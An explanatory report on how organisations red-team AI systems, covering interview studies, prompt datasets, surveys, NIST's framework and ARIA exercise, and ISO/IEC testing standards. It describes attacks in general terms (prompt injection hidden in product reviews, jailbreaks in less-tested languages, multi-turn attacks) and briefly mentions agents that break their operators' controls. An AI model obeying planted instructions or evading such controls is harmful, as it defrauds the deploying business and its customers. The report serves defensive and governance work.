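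Few of the testers used research on the people they were meant to protect. When asked who those people were, the testers gave vague answers, such as teenagers whose mental state AI might affect, or "only consumers". One firm recruited aggressive users to join its attackers, which should help it find deliberate abuse. It also surveyed users and learned that older people who had once received false information from the technology were unlikely to trust it again.

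Experts cannot always predict how people will behave with a chatbot. A company building an AI therapy app asked psychologists for guidance. They knew their patients but had no experience of how people behave with a chatbot, and they supplied standard questionnaires. Users became impatient or anxious when a chatbot asked them the long versions, so the company shortened the questionnaires.

Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. No interviewee is quoted naming a product, so the complaints are weak evidence against any particular tool, such as Microsoft's PyRIT. One tester automated a narrower task. He was short of convincing misinformation to feed into a model, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each false story in several ways, and his whole team adopted the method.

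### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

One of the three obstacles inside organisations that Ren and colleagues name is resistance, where the organisation refuses to make the changes a finding calls for. An outsourced tester described attacking weather prediction software. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors connected to the AI. They also produced false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, which the project's leaders thought might make good promotional material on social media. The leaders were later furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

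Another outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later. He faced this pressure even as an outsider, though one would expect outsiders to feel less of it than employees. The Japanese rule that the attack planner must be independent of the system's manager would not have helped, because the hint came from the tester's own boss.

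Ren and colleagues heard only the testers' side. An attack that pauses weather sensors may well be worth stopping if anyone depends on the forecasts. The rules of engagement should therefore specify who may halt a test and require the final report to mention any halt.

Inertia means that a red team finds little because its organisation discourages it from looking hard. The outside expert's manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online. The manager assumed the engineers had fixed those, but nobody seems to have checked. Hidden instructions still worked on Microsoft's Copilot 144 days after disclosure, so red teams have good reason to try old attacks first.

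A university researcher described a different form of inertia, in which red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it where those colleagues expect and have already built defences. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public, who have no such habits, and using published lists of risks to spot gaps. They also warn that defenders who see the list beforehand may protect the system only against those risks.

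The authors use "mediocracy" for an organisation that accepts the findings but fixes only the worst of them, enough to stay out of trouble. An engineer at an e-commerce company said their employer did not intend to be the least compliant firm in its industry on AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". The engineer thought that regulators were unlikely to single the company out among so many offenders, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

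That strategy depends on regulators punishing only the worst offender. A fixed minimum would defeat it, because a company could fail to meet the minimum even if its rivals did worse. But a company can meet a fixed minimum, such as a list of five thousand banned terms, while ignoring every harm not on the list.

Like OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute, Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early. They also want it to continue throughout development. Their interviews do not test whether starting early helps, because the study does not compare companies that started early with those that started late.

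### Who does the distressing work

People have to review what the attacks produce, which can include violence and pornography. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that his employer gave some guidance in meetings but left staff to look after their own mental health. A researcher compared long sessions of labelling harmful material to sitting through a psychological experiment. People have to do this distressing work to train software that could spare others from it in future.

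Red-teaming often went to people with little power to refuse it. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such staff are also badly placed to insist on a finding that a senior engineer dislikes, so the staffing affects the quality of the results as well as the testers' welfare.

At the e-commerce company, men originally did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Some of those who found it upsetting left, and managers moved others to different work. The managers gradually gave all of the testing to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes from one woman on the team who watched the change happen, so it can't establish how many other companies do the same.

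The therapy company arranged counsellors for users who became distressed while helping to test its app. Employers could offer their own testers counselling too, along with shorter sessions and the right to turn down a category of material without giving a reason. The shop would need little of this when testing for refund fraud, but it should consider these measures before asking a student to spend a week provoking the chatbot into abuse.

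### Where the attack prompts come from

Many red teams start from prompts that somebody else has published. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of such prompts. They found 107 suitable people through Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two sites where researchers share their work, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study mostly describes universities.

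Twelve of the interviewees had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Reuse saves work and makes a new attack easier to compare with older ones, but it means adopting the original authors' idea of harm. BeaverTails, a popular dataset, has 14 categories of harm. One interviewee said it listed more than 100 harmful actions, most of which were the same action in different words. Another said much the same about AdvBench, a set of 500 prompts. A supplier that reports no failures on 500 prompts may therefore have tested far fewer than 500 distinct harmful requests.

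Some people who used existing datasets challenged their contents. One deleted 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench because he disagreed with what it counts as a violation. People who build datasets from scratch make similar choices. A team collecting prompts about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

Four interviewees collected real exchanges between people and chatbots. One fixed 22 categories of risk before the sessions began, while another read users' attempts to trick a social chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Fixing the categories first makes results easier to compare. Sorting afterwards catches more surprises, though another researcher might sort the same material differently. Microsoft advises starting with open-ended testing and then drawing up a list, which gets some of the benefit of both.

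### Deciding what counts as a failure

Many interviewees also found it difficult to decide whether an attack had worked. A model may refuse a request and then answer it in the same reply, or give instructions for a bomb that would never explode. Two interviewees could not decide whether printing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song breached copyright. Another, who had moved abroad for his research, was unsure how to treat questions about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home.

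Most relied on software for at least part of the judging. One competition produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Another interviewee combined three judges: a search for harmful words, a published language-model judge called StrongREJECT, and a judge he had written himself. He hoped each would make up for the others' mistakes, but StrongREJECT could give different scores for the same prompt. Eight of the 22 had people check some of the results, usually without a stated rule for choosing the checkers.

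One interviewee agreed with Microsoft's team that some replies, such as a recipe for poison gas, need a specialist to judge them. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. OpenAI cut off one laboratory's access for breaking its terms of use, because the laboratory's tests required generating harmful content.

A deployer has an easier task here. The shop can check its payment records and chat log to see whether its chatbot paid a false refund or gave out an address, without needing a theory of harm.

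Of the 22 red teamers, 19 tested models with single messages. This is worrying because an attacker can chat with a model for a while before making a harmful request. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Singhania and colleagues in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

The second set of interviews gives some reason to doubt Ren and colleagues' view that red-teaming is more systematic and more ethically motivated in universities than in companies. PhD students who took their harm categories from an earlier dataset were in a similar position to the tester who took keywords from a manager, although the students were freer to choose another list.

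Both studies also found that testers rarely knew much about the people who would use the system. Since the two groups of interviewees were so different, the problem is probably not limited to China or to companies. However, both research teams study how people interact with computers, a field that values user research, so they were likely to notice when it was missing.

### How common any of this is

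Interviews can show how red-teaming goes wrong. The weather episode, for example, gives the order of events, which may help a manager recognise the early signs. But interviews cannot show how often this happens, because people with a grievance may be keener to talk, and their friends may share it. "Eleven of 15" therefore describes only the people interviewed and is not an estimate for companies in general.

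Interviewees can also remember events as better than they were. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read their interviewees' published papers and datasets beforehand and based their questions on them. Researchers usually cannot do this for confidential work inside a company.

No survey reliably supplies the missing numbers. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official UK government survey for DSIT and the Home Office, has the best sample. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises heads of security, has the most relevant question. Four companies that sell testing or security products have also sponsored polls. Their results appear in BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025), Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*, THE Journal's *Education's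 AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and the Home Office | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses | Security practices for AI risks, among businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% |
| IANS, with Artico Search | 113 heads of security | Use of AI-specific red-teaming and adversarial testing | 16% |
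| SandboxAQ, in BetaNews | Over 100 security leaders in the US and EU | A full AI-specific security assessment | 28% |
| Applause, in Data Centre Solutions | Over 4,400 people worldwide | "Rigorous testing practices like red teaming" | A third |
| Kiteworks, in THE Journal | The education share of 225 people in 10 industries | AI red-teaming | 6% |
| QualiZeal, in Deccan Chronicle | 101 US quality and technology leaders | A purpose-built approach to AI testing | 15% |

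The British survey did not cover red-teaming specifically, but red-teaming is only one of many possible security practices, so presumably well under 24% of those businesses do it. Another 31% of them had no plans for any such practices. Only 13% of all the businesses surveyed had done penetration testing in the previous year, so the low figures are not peculiar to AI.

The IANS figures describe organisations large enough to have a head of security. About 71% had not yet done adversarial testing of their AI, and 37% said it was not a priority. The other 29% had done it, a figure IANS also gives in *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, but only 16% said they used AI-specific red-teaming. Perhaps the rest had tried it once but did not do it regularly. Even with a random sample of 113, the 16% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. IANS also has a commercial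 interest in alarming results, because it sells advice on the problem.

The vendors' polls are much weaker evidence. A "full" security assessment may not include an attack, and a company that tests its AI thoroughly with ordinary tools might truthfully say it has no "purpose-built" approach. The Kiteworks figure is the weakest. If its 225 respondents were spread evenly over the ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and 6% of them would be one or two people. In its headline, THE Journal turned this into a claim that only 6% of "student-facing systems" are tested.

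SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work. Those practitioners use AI to help them attack, and the target may be an ordinary computer network, so the figure does not show how many of them test AI systems.

At a guess, between a sixth and a third of organisations with a head of security have red-teamed any of their AI, and far fewer do it regularly. This fits with a survey result in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026). More than 300 security professionals said their organisations most often protected AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made for AI.

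McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* covers obstacles to responsible AI in about 500 organisations, but has no figure for red-teaming. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier. Organisations that had made someone clearly responsible averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those that had not. McKinsey sells help with such programmes, and well-run organisations may simply be more likely both to assign responsibility and to score well. Having someone responsible is also not enough, since the leaders in charge of the weather software followed the tests closely and then stopped them.

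## NIST's framework, and an exercise that tried it out

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023, also includes making someone clearly responsible for AI risk. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers every kind of AI, so in July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The profile has 12 categories of risk and just over 200 suggested actions, about a dozen of which mention red-teaming or adversarial testing.

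| Function | What it would mean for the online shop | NIST's suggestions on red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who answers for the chatbot and how much risk is acceptable | Write procedures for measuring risk, with exercises such as red-teaming |
| Map | Work out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong | Use red-teaming or similar methods to look for unforeseen failures |
| Measure | Test the chatbot | Test for prompt injection, leaks and bias, with testers who did not develop the model |
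| Manage | Act on the results | Use red-teaming to check that fixes and other controls work |

### What a company would have to do

One of the actions is to "Document the instructions given to data annotators or AI red-teamers." The shop could do this by filing the testers' briefing with their results. This takes almost no effort and helps later readers interpret the results, since testers briefed to look for rude replies will probably not find many refund tricks.

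Another action is to "Perform AI red-teaming to assess resilience against" attacks including prompt injection, phishing content, data poisoning and sponge attacks. The shop would have to plant instructions in product reviews, ask the chatbot to write convincing scam emails, and send it inputs that are slow to process. It could not check a rented model's training data for poisoning, so it would have to ask the developer. NIST accepts that not every action suits every organisation. But it doesn't say how many attempts to make or how to recognise resilience, so a shop could plant a single review and count the action as done.

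The rule on independence also has a loophole. Testers should be people "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same GAI model" (GAI is generative AI). The shop's programmers built the chatbot but not the model inside it, so the rule, read literally, would let them test their own work.

Some of the other actions fill gaps in the guides from Japan and the advisory firms. NIST wants companies to set minimum thresholds for approving a launch and to record how red-teaming results affected that decision. It also suggests measuring the rate at which a company carries out the recommendations from its security checks. This is a better target than reducing the number of vulnerabilities found, which a company could do by hiring worse testers. A manager could still raise the rate by doing the easy fixes first. For deployers, the most relevant action is to reassess a third-party model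 after connecting it to documents through RAG.

Fraud is not one of the 12 risk categories. The closest is information security, but its short definition covers help for hackers and attacks on a system's availability, training data, code or model weights. That doesn't include a thief who talks the chatbot into a £50 refund, so the shop would have to add fraud, its main worry, to the list.

### Four kinds of team

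NIST distinguishes red teams by who does the attacking:

- members of the public, who need no technical skill and are more effective in large groups
- experts in the subject or in a field such as cybersecurity
- a combination, in which experts might check or improve the public's prompts
- people working with generative AI, which can cost less than using people alone.

NIST says that the quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's expertise and background, and that the results should get further analysis before managers act on them. NIST leaves the choice of team to the company.

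The suggested actions also do not specify how long the testers should have, how much of the system they should see, or who should read their report. Early exercises had differed most on these points.

### Six early exercises

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to develop standards for red-teaming, and the following February Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop to help. The university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises the discussion. Hoda Heidari, one of the speakers, presented a comparison of six exercises from the study she co-wrote with Feffer and Sinha.

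| Exercise | Who attacked | Rounds | Examples published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 1 | Crowdworkers | One | All 38,961 attacks |
| DEF CON, various models | People at the conference | One | None |
| DeepMind, Gopher | Language models | One | Some |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Subject experts | One | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Subject experts | Several | Some |
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | Subject experts | Several | None |

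The purposes of the exercises varied as much as the teams. Anthropic's test of Claude 2 focused on risks to national security, while other exercises looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. When time is short, a broad aim can discourage testers from exploring, although it is meant to encourage them. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. At least two exercises with more resources lasted six or seven months before release.

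Most human testers used the model through an API, but some experts got a version without its safeguards. The language models that attacked Gopher were limited instead by the supply of prompts and computing power.

All six exercises found problems, and Feffer and Sinha think they revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. None led to a decision to withhold the model, but the sample includes only publicised exercises, and a company that quietly drops a model has little reason to publish a report on it. A more serious problem is that the developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could not judge whether they had worked.

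The study also covers 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private information. The shop worries mostly about the second kind, so much of the published research will be of limited use to it.

Heidari proposed that guidelines should require organisers to state, before an exercise, what they are testing, the threat model, the criteria for success and how they chose the team. During the exercise, they would record the testers' time, computing power, instructions and access. Afterwards, they would decide who may read and verify the report, and plan the fixes. Feffer and Sinha have a longer version of this list, with some blunter questions, such as who is in charge of the fix.

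NIST cited the study in its July 2024 profile but adopted only part of this list. Two companies could therefore follow the profile and still run exercises as different as those at DEF CON and OpenAI.

### The October 2024 exercise

An online contest in September and October 2024 tested NIST's categories in practice. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran it with NIST as part of a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three invented settings, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

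The organisers then chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security held on 24–26 October. Their paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describes two teams attacking systems from four companies that had applied to take part. The red teamers tried to produce failures in six risk categories and judged whether NIST's profile was a useful guide for doing so.

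The paper gives no detailed results and refers only to an "undisclosed" government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, identifies the exercise as part of NIST's programme. It lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. It also puts the number of participants at around 40, not 30. The larger figure may include people who were not red teamers, but neither account explains the difference.

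According to The Decoder, the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days, or between three and five per person, depending on which headcount is right. This shows that a few dozen people with no inside knowledge of a product can find many workarounds quickly. The total can't be used to judge how secure any of the systems was without the number of attempts and a rule for when two workarounds count as the same.

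Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Microsoft had found that safety training in English carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in its Phi-3.5 models. The smaller amount of text online in languages such as Marathi or Gujarati would not explain the result in Russian. The shop should test its chatbot in every language its customers use, however common the language is.

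### Categories that were too vague

The Decoder also reports that some of NIST's categories were too vaguely defined to be useful, but does not name them. A likely candidate is "human-AI configuration", which covers trusting AI too much, irrationally avoiding it and becoming emotionally attached to it. A tester looking at one friendly reply from a chatbot could hardly tell which of these it would cause, if any. "Information integrity" is also hard to apply, because it includes content that may not distinguish fact from opinion, as a great deal of ordinary writing does not.

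The organisers may have expected this result. In their paper, they cite a criticism that popular lists of harms are too general for most exercises, and say they designed the work partly to address it. The shop could fix the problem fairly simply by writing, under "data privacy", that the chatbot fails if it reveals an address to anyone except the customer who lives there. Two testers would then nearly always agree on whether an attack had worked.

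### Why the report did not come out

The participants wrote a report, but it was never published. One of them confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short blog post on a Williams College site, and noted that the date was January 2025, the month President Trump took office. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under Biden. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

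These accounts are mostly anonymous, and The Decoder took them from another outlet, so the motive is uncertain, though the timing fits. In July 2025 the new administration published an AI action plan that called for this kind of red-teaming. The plan also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework, which is different from defining the categories more precisely.

The Decoder reports that representatives of the companies that lent their systems were present, so those companies could learn from the findings. Other users of the systems had to wait for a journalist to report them. Anyone who joins a public exercise should get a written agreement beforehand on who will publish the results, and by when.

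### What NIST has issued since

One centre now does most of NIST's work on testing AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, in some places where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so a thorough search for its guidance needs both terms.

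The documents that follow set no requirements for red teams, but several would improve a red-team report. In a draft on benchmarks, CAISI advises evaluators to state their uncertainty and not to generalise a result beyond what they tested, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. If the shop makes 100 independent attempts at a false refund and all of them fail, it should not report a success rate of zero, because an attack that works 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row in about one case in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical models for evaluations that confuse different measures of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

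CAISI also worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to write a paper based on a public contest to attack AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* introduces the paper. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that uses its own data to grade models in selected areas.

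*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the newest document, is a draft dictionary of attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST intends it as a basis for later standards and practice guides. Agreed terms would make red-team reports easier to compare, but they would not ensure that the testing was thorough.

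NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents. They concern agents that break their operator's controls when neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. An agent that issued a refund because of a prompt injection would not count, since an attacker told it to. The practices matter more to red teams that test powerful agents than to other red teams, because a powerful agent may do something unplanned during the test. The advice includes checking that the monitoring works, being able to shut the agent down, and strengthening containment before starting again.

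NIST's planned "control overlays", sets of security measures adapted to particular kinds of AI system, may be closer to a checklist. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that they would accompany a cybersecurity profile for AI. An auditor can check specific measures far more easily than a suggestion to red-team.

Government testing of the most advanced models is voluntary as well. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing how well these models can hack, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that an executive order gave a new group some work that officials thought CAISI was already doing. CAISI should still be able to evaluate models,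 but it may no longer be free to publish its findings.

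## ISO's standards: certified management and a draft method for red-teaming

NIST's framework has no official certificate, so a company that wants one to show its customers may turn to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO published this standard in December 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two bodies are also writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on how to test AI, and its planned Part 7 is about red-teaming. A 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, and a company can hold one without following the testing methods in the 42119 series.

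### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on testing

The numbered clauses apply to every company that wants the certificate. An annex adds 38 controls, which are the parts that matter most for testing. A company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

| Clause or control | What the company must do | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 Risk assessment | Assess AI risks by a method that gives consistent, comparable results | List false refunds and leaked addresses, and rate them |
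| 6.1.3 Risk treatment | Choose controls and justify any it leaves out | Decide whether to test, limit refunds or have staff approve them |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Document its checks and the criteria for using them | Write down how staff will test the chatbot |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Monitor the live system and plan repairs and updates | Read a sample of replies each week |
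| 9.2 Internal audit | Check its own management system at planned intervals | Have someone outside the chatbot team inspect the records |
| 10.2 Corrective action | Respond to failures and deal with their causes | Find out why a customer received a stranger's address |

None of the clauses or controls requires red-teaming by name. The closest, A.6.2.4, leaves the choice of tests to the company. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming the same for a specific intended use. Both compare the system with written requirements, and cheating the shop is not an intended use. If the shop never wrote that the chatbot must refuse refunds on goods nobody bought, the chatbot can pass every check and still grant those refunds.

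### Passing the audit with almost no attacks

An accredited certifier normally audits in two stages, first reading the company's documents, then interviewing staff and sampling records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The auditor may ask to see test results but does not have to test the AI system directly. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

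Suppose the shop plans to ask the chatbot 50 ordinary customer questions before each release and require 48 correct answers. Staff run the test, file the results and get a manager's signature. In its risk assessment, the shop rates refund fraud as a low risk because each refund is at most £50. The shop could still get its certificate even though nobody tested the chatbot by attacking it, because it made a plan, gave reasons for it and followed it.

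The auditor could object in several other situations:

- The plan promises attacks before each release, but the shop has no record of any.
- The chatbot got only 45 answers right, and the shop launched it anyway without recording why.
- The shop raised the refund limit to £500 and did not reassess the risk.
- The risk assessment ignores the product reviews that the chatbot reads.

Any competent auditor could find the missing records. Noticing the problem with the reviews takes someone who has heard of prompt injection.

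### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to ensure that auditors have this kind of knowledge. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Accreditation bodies can use 42006 to assess the certifiers.

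Microsoft 365 Copilot got its certificate in March 2025, four months before 42006 came out, so its certifier could not have followed the final rules. Those rules might have made no difference, because an auditor trained under 42006 still judges the management system, not the product.

Some companies advertise the certificate as if it settled such questions. In a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra claims that its certification lets clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that can take months. This is bad advice for any client whose customers' data will pass through the product. The South African security firm Snode is more careful. Its press release, ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026), makes clear that the certifier assessed its management system. But Snode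 sells AI for cyber defence, and buyers would presumably also want to know how well that AI withstands attacks.

A buyer should therefore ask a certified supplier for three documents. The certificate shows whether its scope includes the product on sale, the "statement of applicability" lists the controls the supplier left out, and the latest red-team report, if there is one, shows what happened when testers attacked the product.

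### Part 2: testing AI like other software

ISO/IEC 42119 gives more detail on the tests themselves. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The work took more than five years, according to ETRI, a South Korean research institute that helped lead it.

Part 2 requires testers to follow the test process in 29119-2 and document their work as 29119-3 specifies. The process has three levels: rules for the whole organisation, management of a particular project, and the tests themselves. A red-team exercise fits easily into this process, although it was not designed for red-teaming.

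| 29119 process | A red-team exercise at the shop |
|---|---|
| Organisational rules | No chatbot goes live until someone has attacked it |
| Planning | Write the threat model, rank the risks and choose the attacks |
| Monitoring and control | Track progress, and stop if a real customer's address appears |
| Design | Write the attacks and decide what counts as success |
| Environment and data | Set up a copy of the chatbot with invented orders |
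| Execution | Run the attacks and log every reply |
| Incident reporting | Describe each successful attack so that a programmer can repeat it |
| Completion | Report the results and keep the attacks for the next test |

Most of the Japanese guide's fifteen steps have a counterpart in 29119. The main omissions are the budget approval at the start and the improvement plan at the end, which 29119 leaves to others.

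Testers choose which tests to run according to risk. They identify what could go wrong, rank each risk by its combined likelihood and consequences, and choose a treatment. ISO/IEC accepts that the best treatment is sometimes not a test, and that a company may accept a risk or transfer it to someone else. This is sensible, as the shop's refund limit shows, but it also makes testing easy to avoid, because a shop that decides prompt injection is unlikely can accept the risk and still follow Part 2.

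For AI systems, Part 2 adds two stages to the usual sequence of software tests. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing examines the model itself. Both typically come after tests of small pieces of code and before integration testing, which checks that the components work together. A shop that rents its model cannot test data quality, because it never sees the training data. But the chatbot's worst faults are more likely to appear during integration, when it first gets access to the refund tool.

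Part 2 also treats repeating the model tests after launch as essential. This suits a deployer whose supplier may change the model without notice.

### What Parts 7 and 8 will cover

As planned, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will define red-teaming terms and give guidance on identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and running exercises, reporting findings, and fitting red-teaming into a system's life cycle. It is meant for every type of AI, and its methods will follow 29119 "as appropriate".

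According to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*, ETRI is the editor of Part 7 and hopes its procedures will be used in healthcare, finance and defence. Since ETRI also worked on Part 2, Part 7 will probably treat red-teaming as a kind of software testing, with a plan before the attacks and an incident report after each successful attack, which would benefit many red teams.

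ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which Singapore proposed, is narrower. It covers generative AI systems that take text and produce text, and it combines benchmarks with red-teaming. The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts, which leaves out data poisoning, model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers) and ordinary penetration testing.

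The reason given is that governments and industry mostly red-team with prompts today. That is true, but Majumdar and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues criticise this habit, and a standard could make it harder to break. A test limited to prompts would have missed the video flaw that Microsoft's red team found. At the shop, lies typed into the chat are clearly within the draft's scope, and a forged request sent straight to the payment software is clearly outside it. It is unclear whether the scope covers instructions hidden in a product review, because they reach the model as text but the attacker never uses the chat. The final version needs to settle this, since planted text is among the most serious threats to a chatbot that reads documents.

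### How far the drafts have got

Neither part is finished. Part 7 reached ISO's stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025, which means that the committee has registered the project and experts are working on the text. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed Part 7 as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 8 is also at stage 20.00, although a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*.

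The usual next step is stage 30.00, when national standards bodies comment on a committee draft. The draft then goes to a vote before publication at stage 60.00. The joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), allowed a year between consultation and publication for a recent amendment to its terminology standard. Part 2 took about five months from the draft for voting to publication. At a guess, Part 7 will not appear before the middle of 2027, so a company planning an exercise this winter should use one of the existing guides.

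IMDA and EnterpriseSG's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called Part 8 "the first international standard of its kind" in April, when it was still a proposal.

### What a technical specification can certify

Parts 2, 7 and 8 are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects that are still changing, rather than full International Standards. A full standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO's monthly list of drafts, while a technical specification needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's voting members.

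A technical specification can still contain requirements. Part 2 does, so a company can claim that its testing conforms to Part 2, and an outsider can check the claim. The claim covers only how the testing was done, so a company could conform fully even if every attack it tried succeeded.

The planned scope of Part 7 mentions only guidance. If the final text contains no requirements, nobody can properly certify a tester or a chatbot against it, and a vendor that advertises itself as "certified to ISO 42119-7" would be claiming a certification that can't exist. Part 8 is supposed to contain both requirements and guidance, so an assessor might be able to confirm that a test met its requirements.

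To certify the chatbot itself, someone would also have to set a pass mark, decide who may run the tests, and say how long a result remains valid after the developer updates the model. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that its AI committee has formed a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment specialists to work on schemes for AI systems. It also says that 42006 can form part of wider schemes for certifying AI products.

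In the meantime, a company can make its 42001 certificate more informative by committing to more in its verification plan. If the shop's plan requires it to attack the chatbot before every release, using a process based on Part 2, the auditor can ask for the test plan, logs and incident reports, and the shop can fail its audit for skipping the attacks. ISO could encourage this in ISO/IEC 42003, its planned guidance on applying 42001. MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark with 43,000 prompts, is helping to write that guidance. It wants benchmarking to continue throughout a system's life, and there is no obvious reason to leave out red-teaming.

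### Should red-teaming have a standard method?

The main argument for a standard is that it would make red-team results comparable. A shop choosing between two chatbot suppliers can conclude very little from their red-team reports if the testers used different methods. ISO/IEC describes current methods as fragmented and says model developers are among those asking for standardisation. IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the two Singaporean agencies behind the April announcement, expect Part 8 to make results easier to reproduce and compare. MLCommons also says that standards set a minimum for acceptable practice, but it has an interest in the outcome because Parts 2 and 3 of the series already cite its benchmarks.

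Test results under Part 8 may be harder to compare than its supporters hope, because the proposal rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose an attack on the shop's chatbot works 2% of the time, and two testing firms both follow Part 8. One makes 50 independent attempts and has a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The other makes 500 and is almost certain to see at least one. One firm could therefore report a weakness that the other missed, even though both followed the standard.

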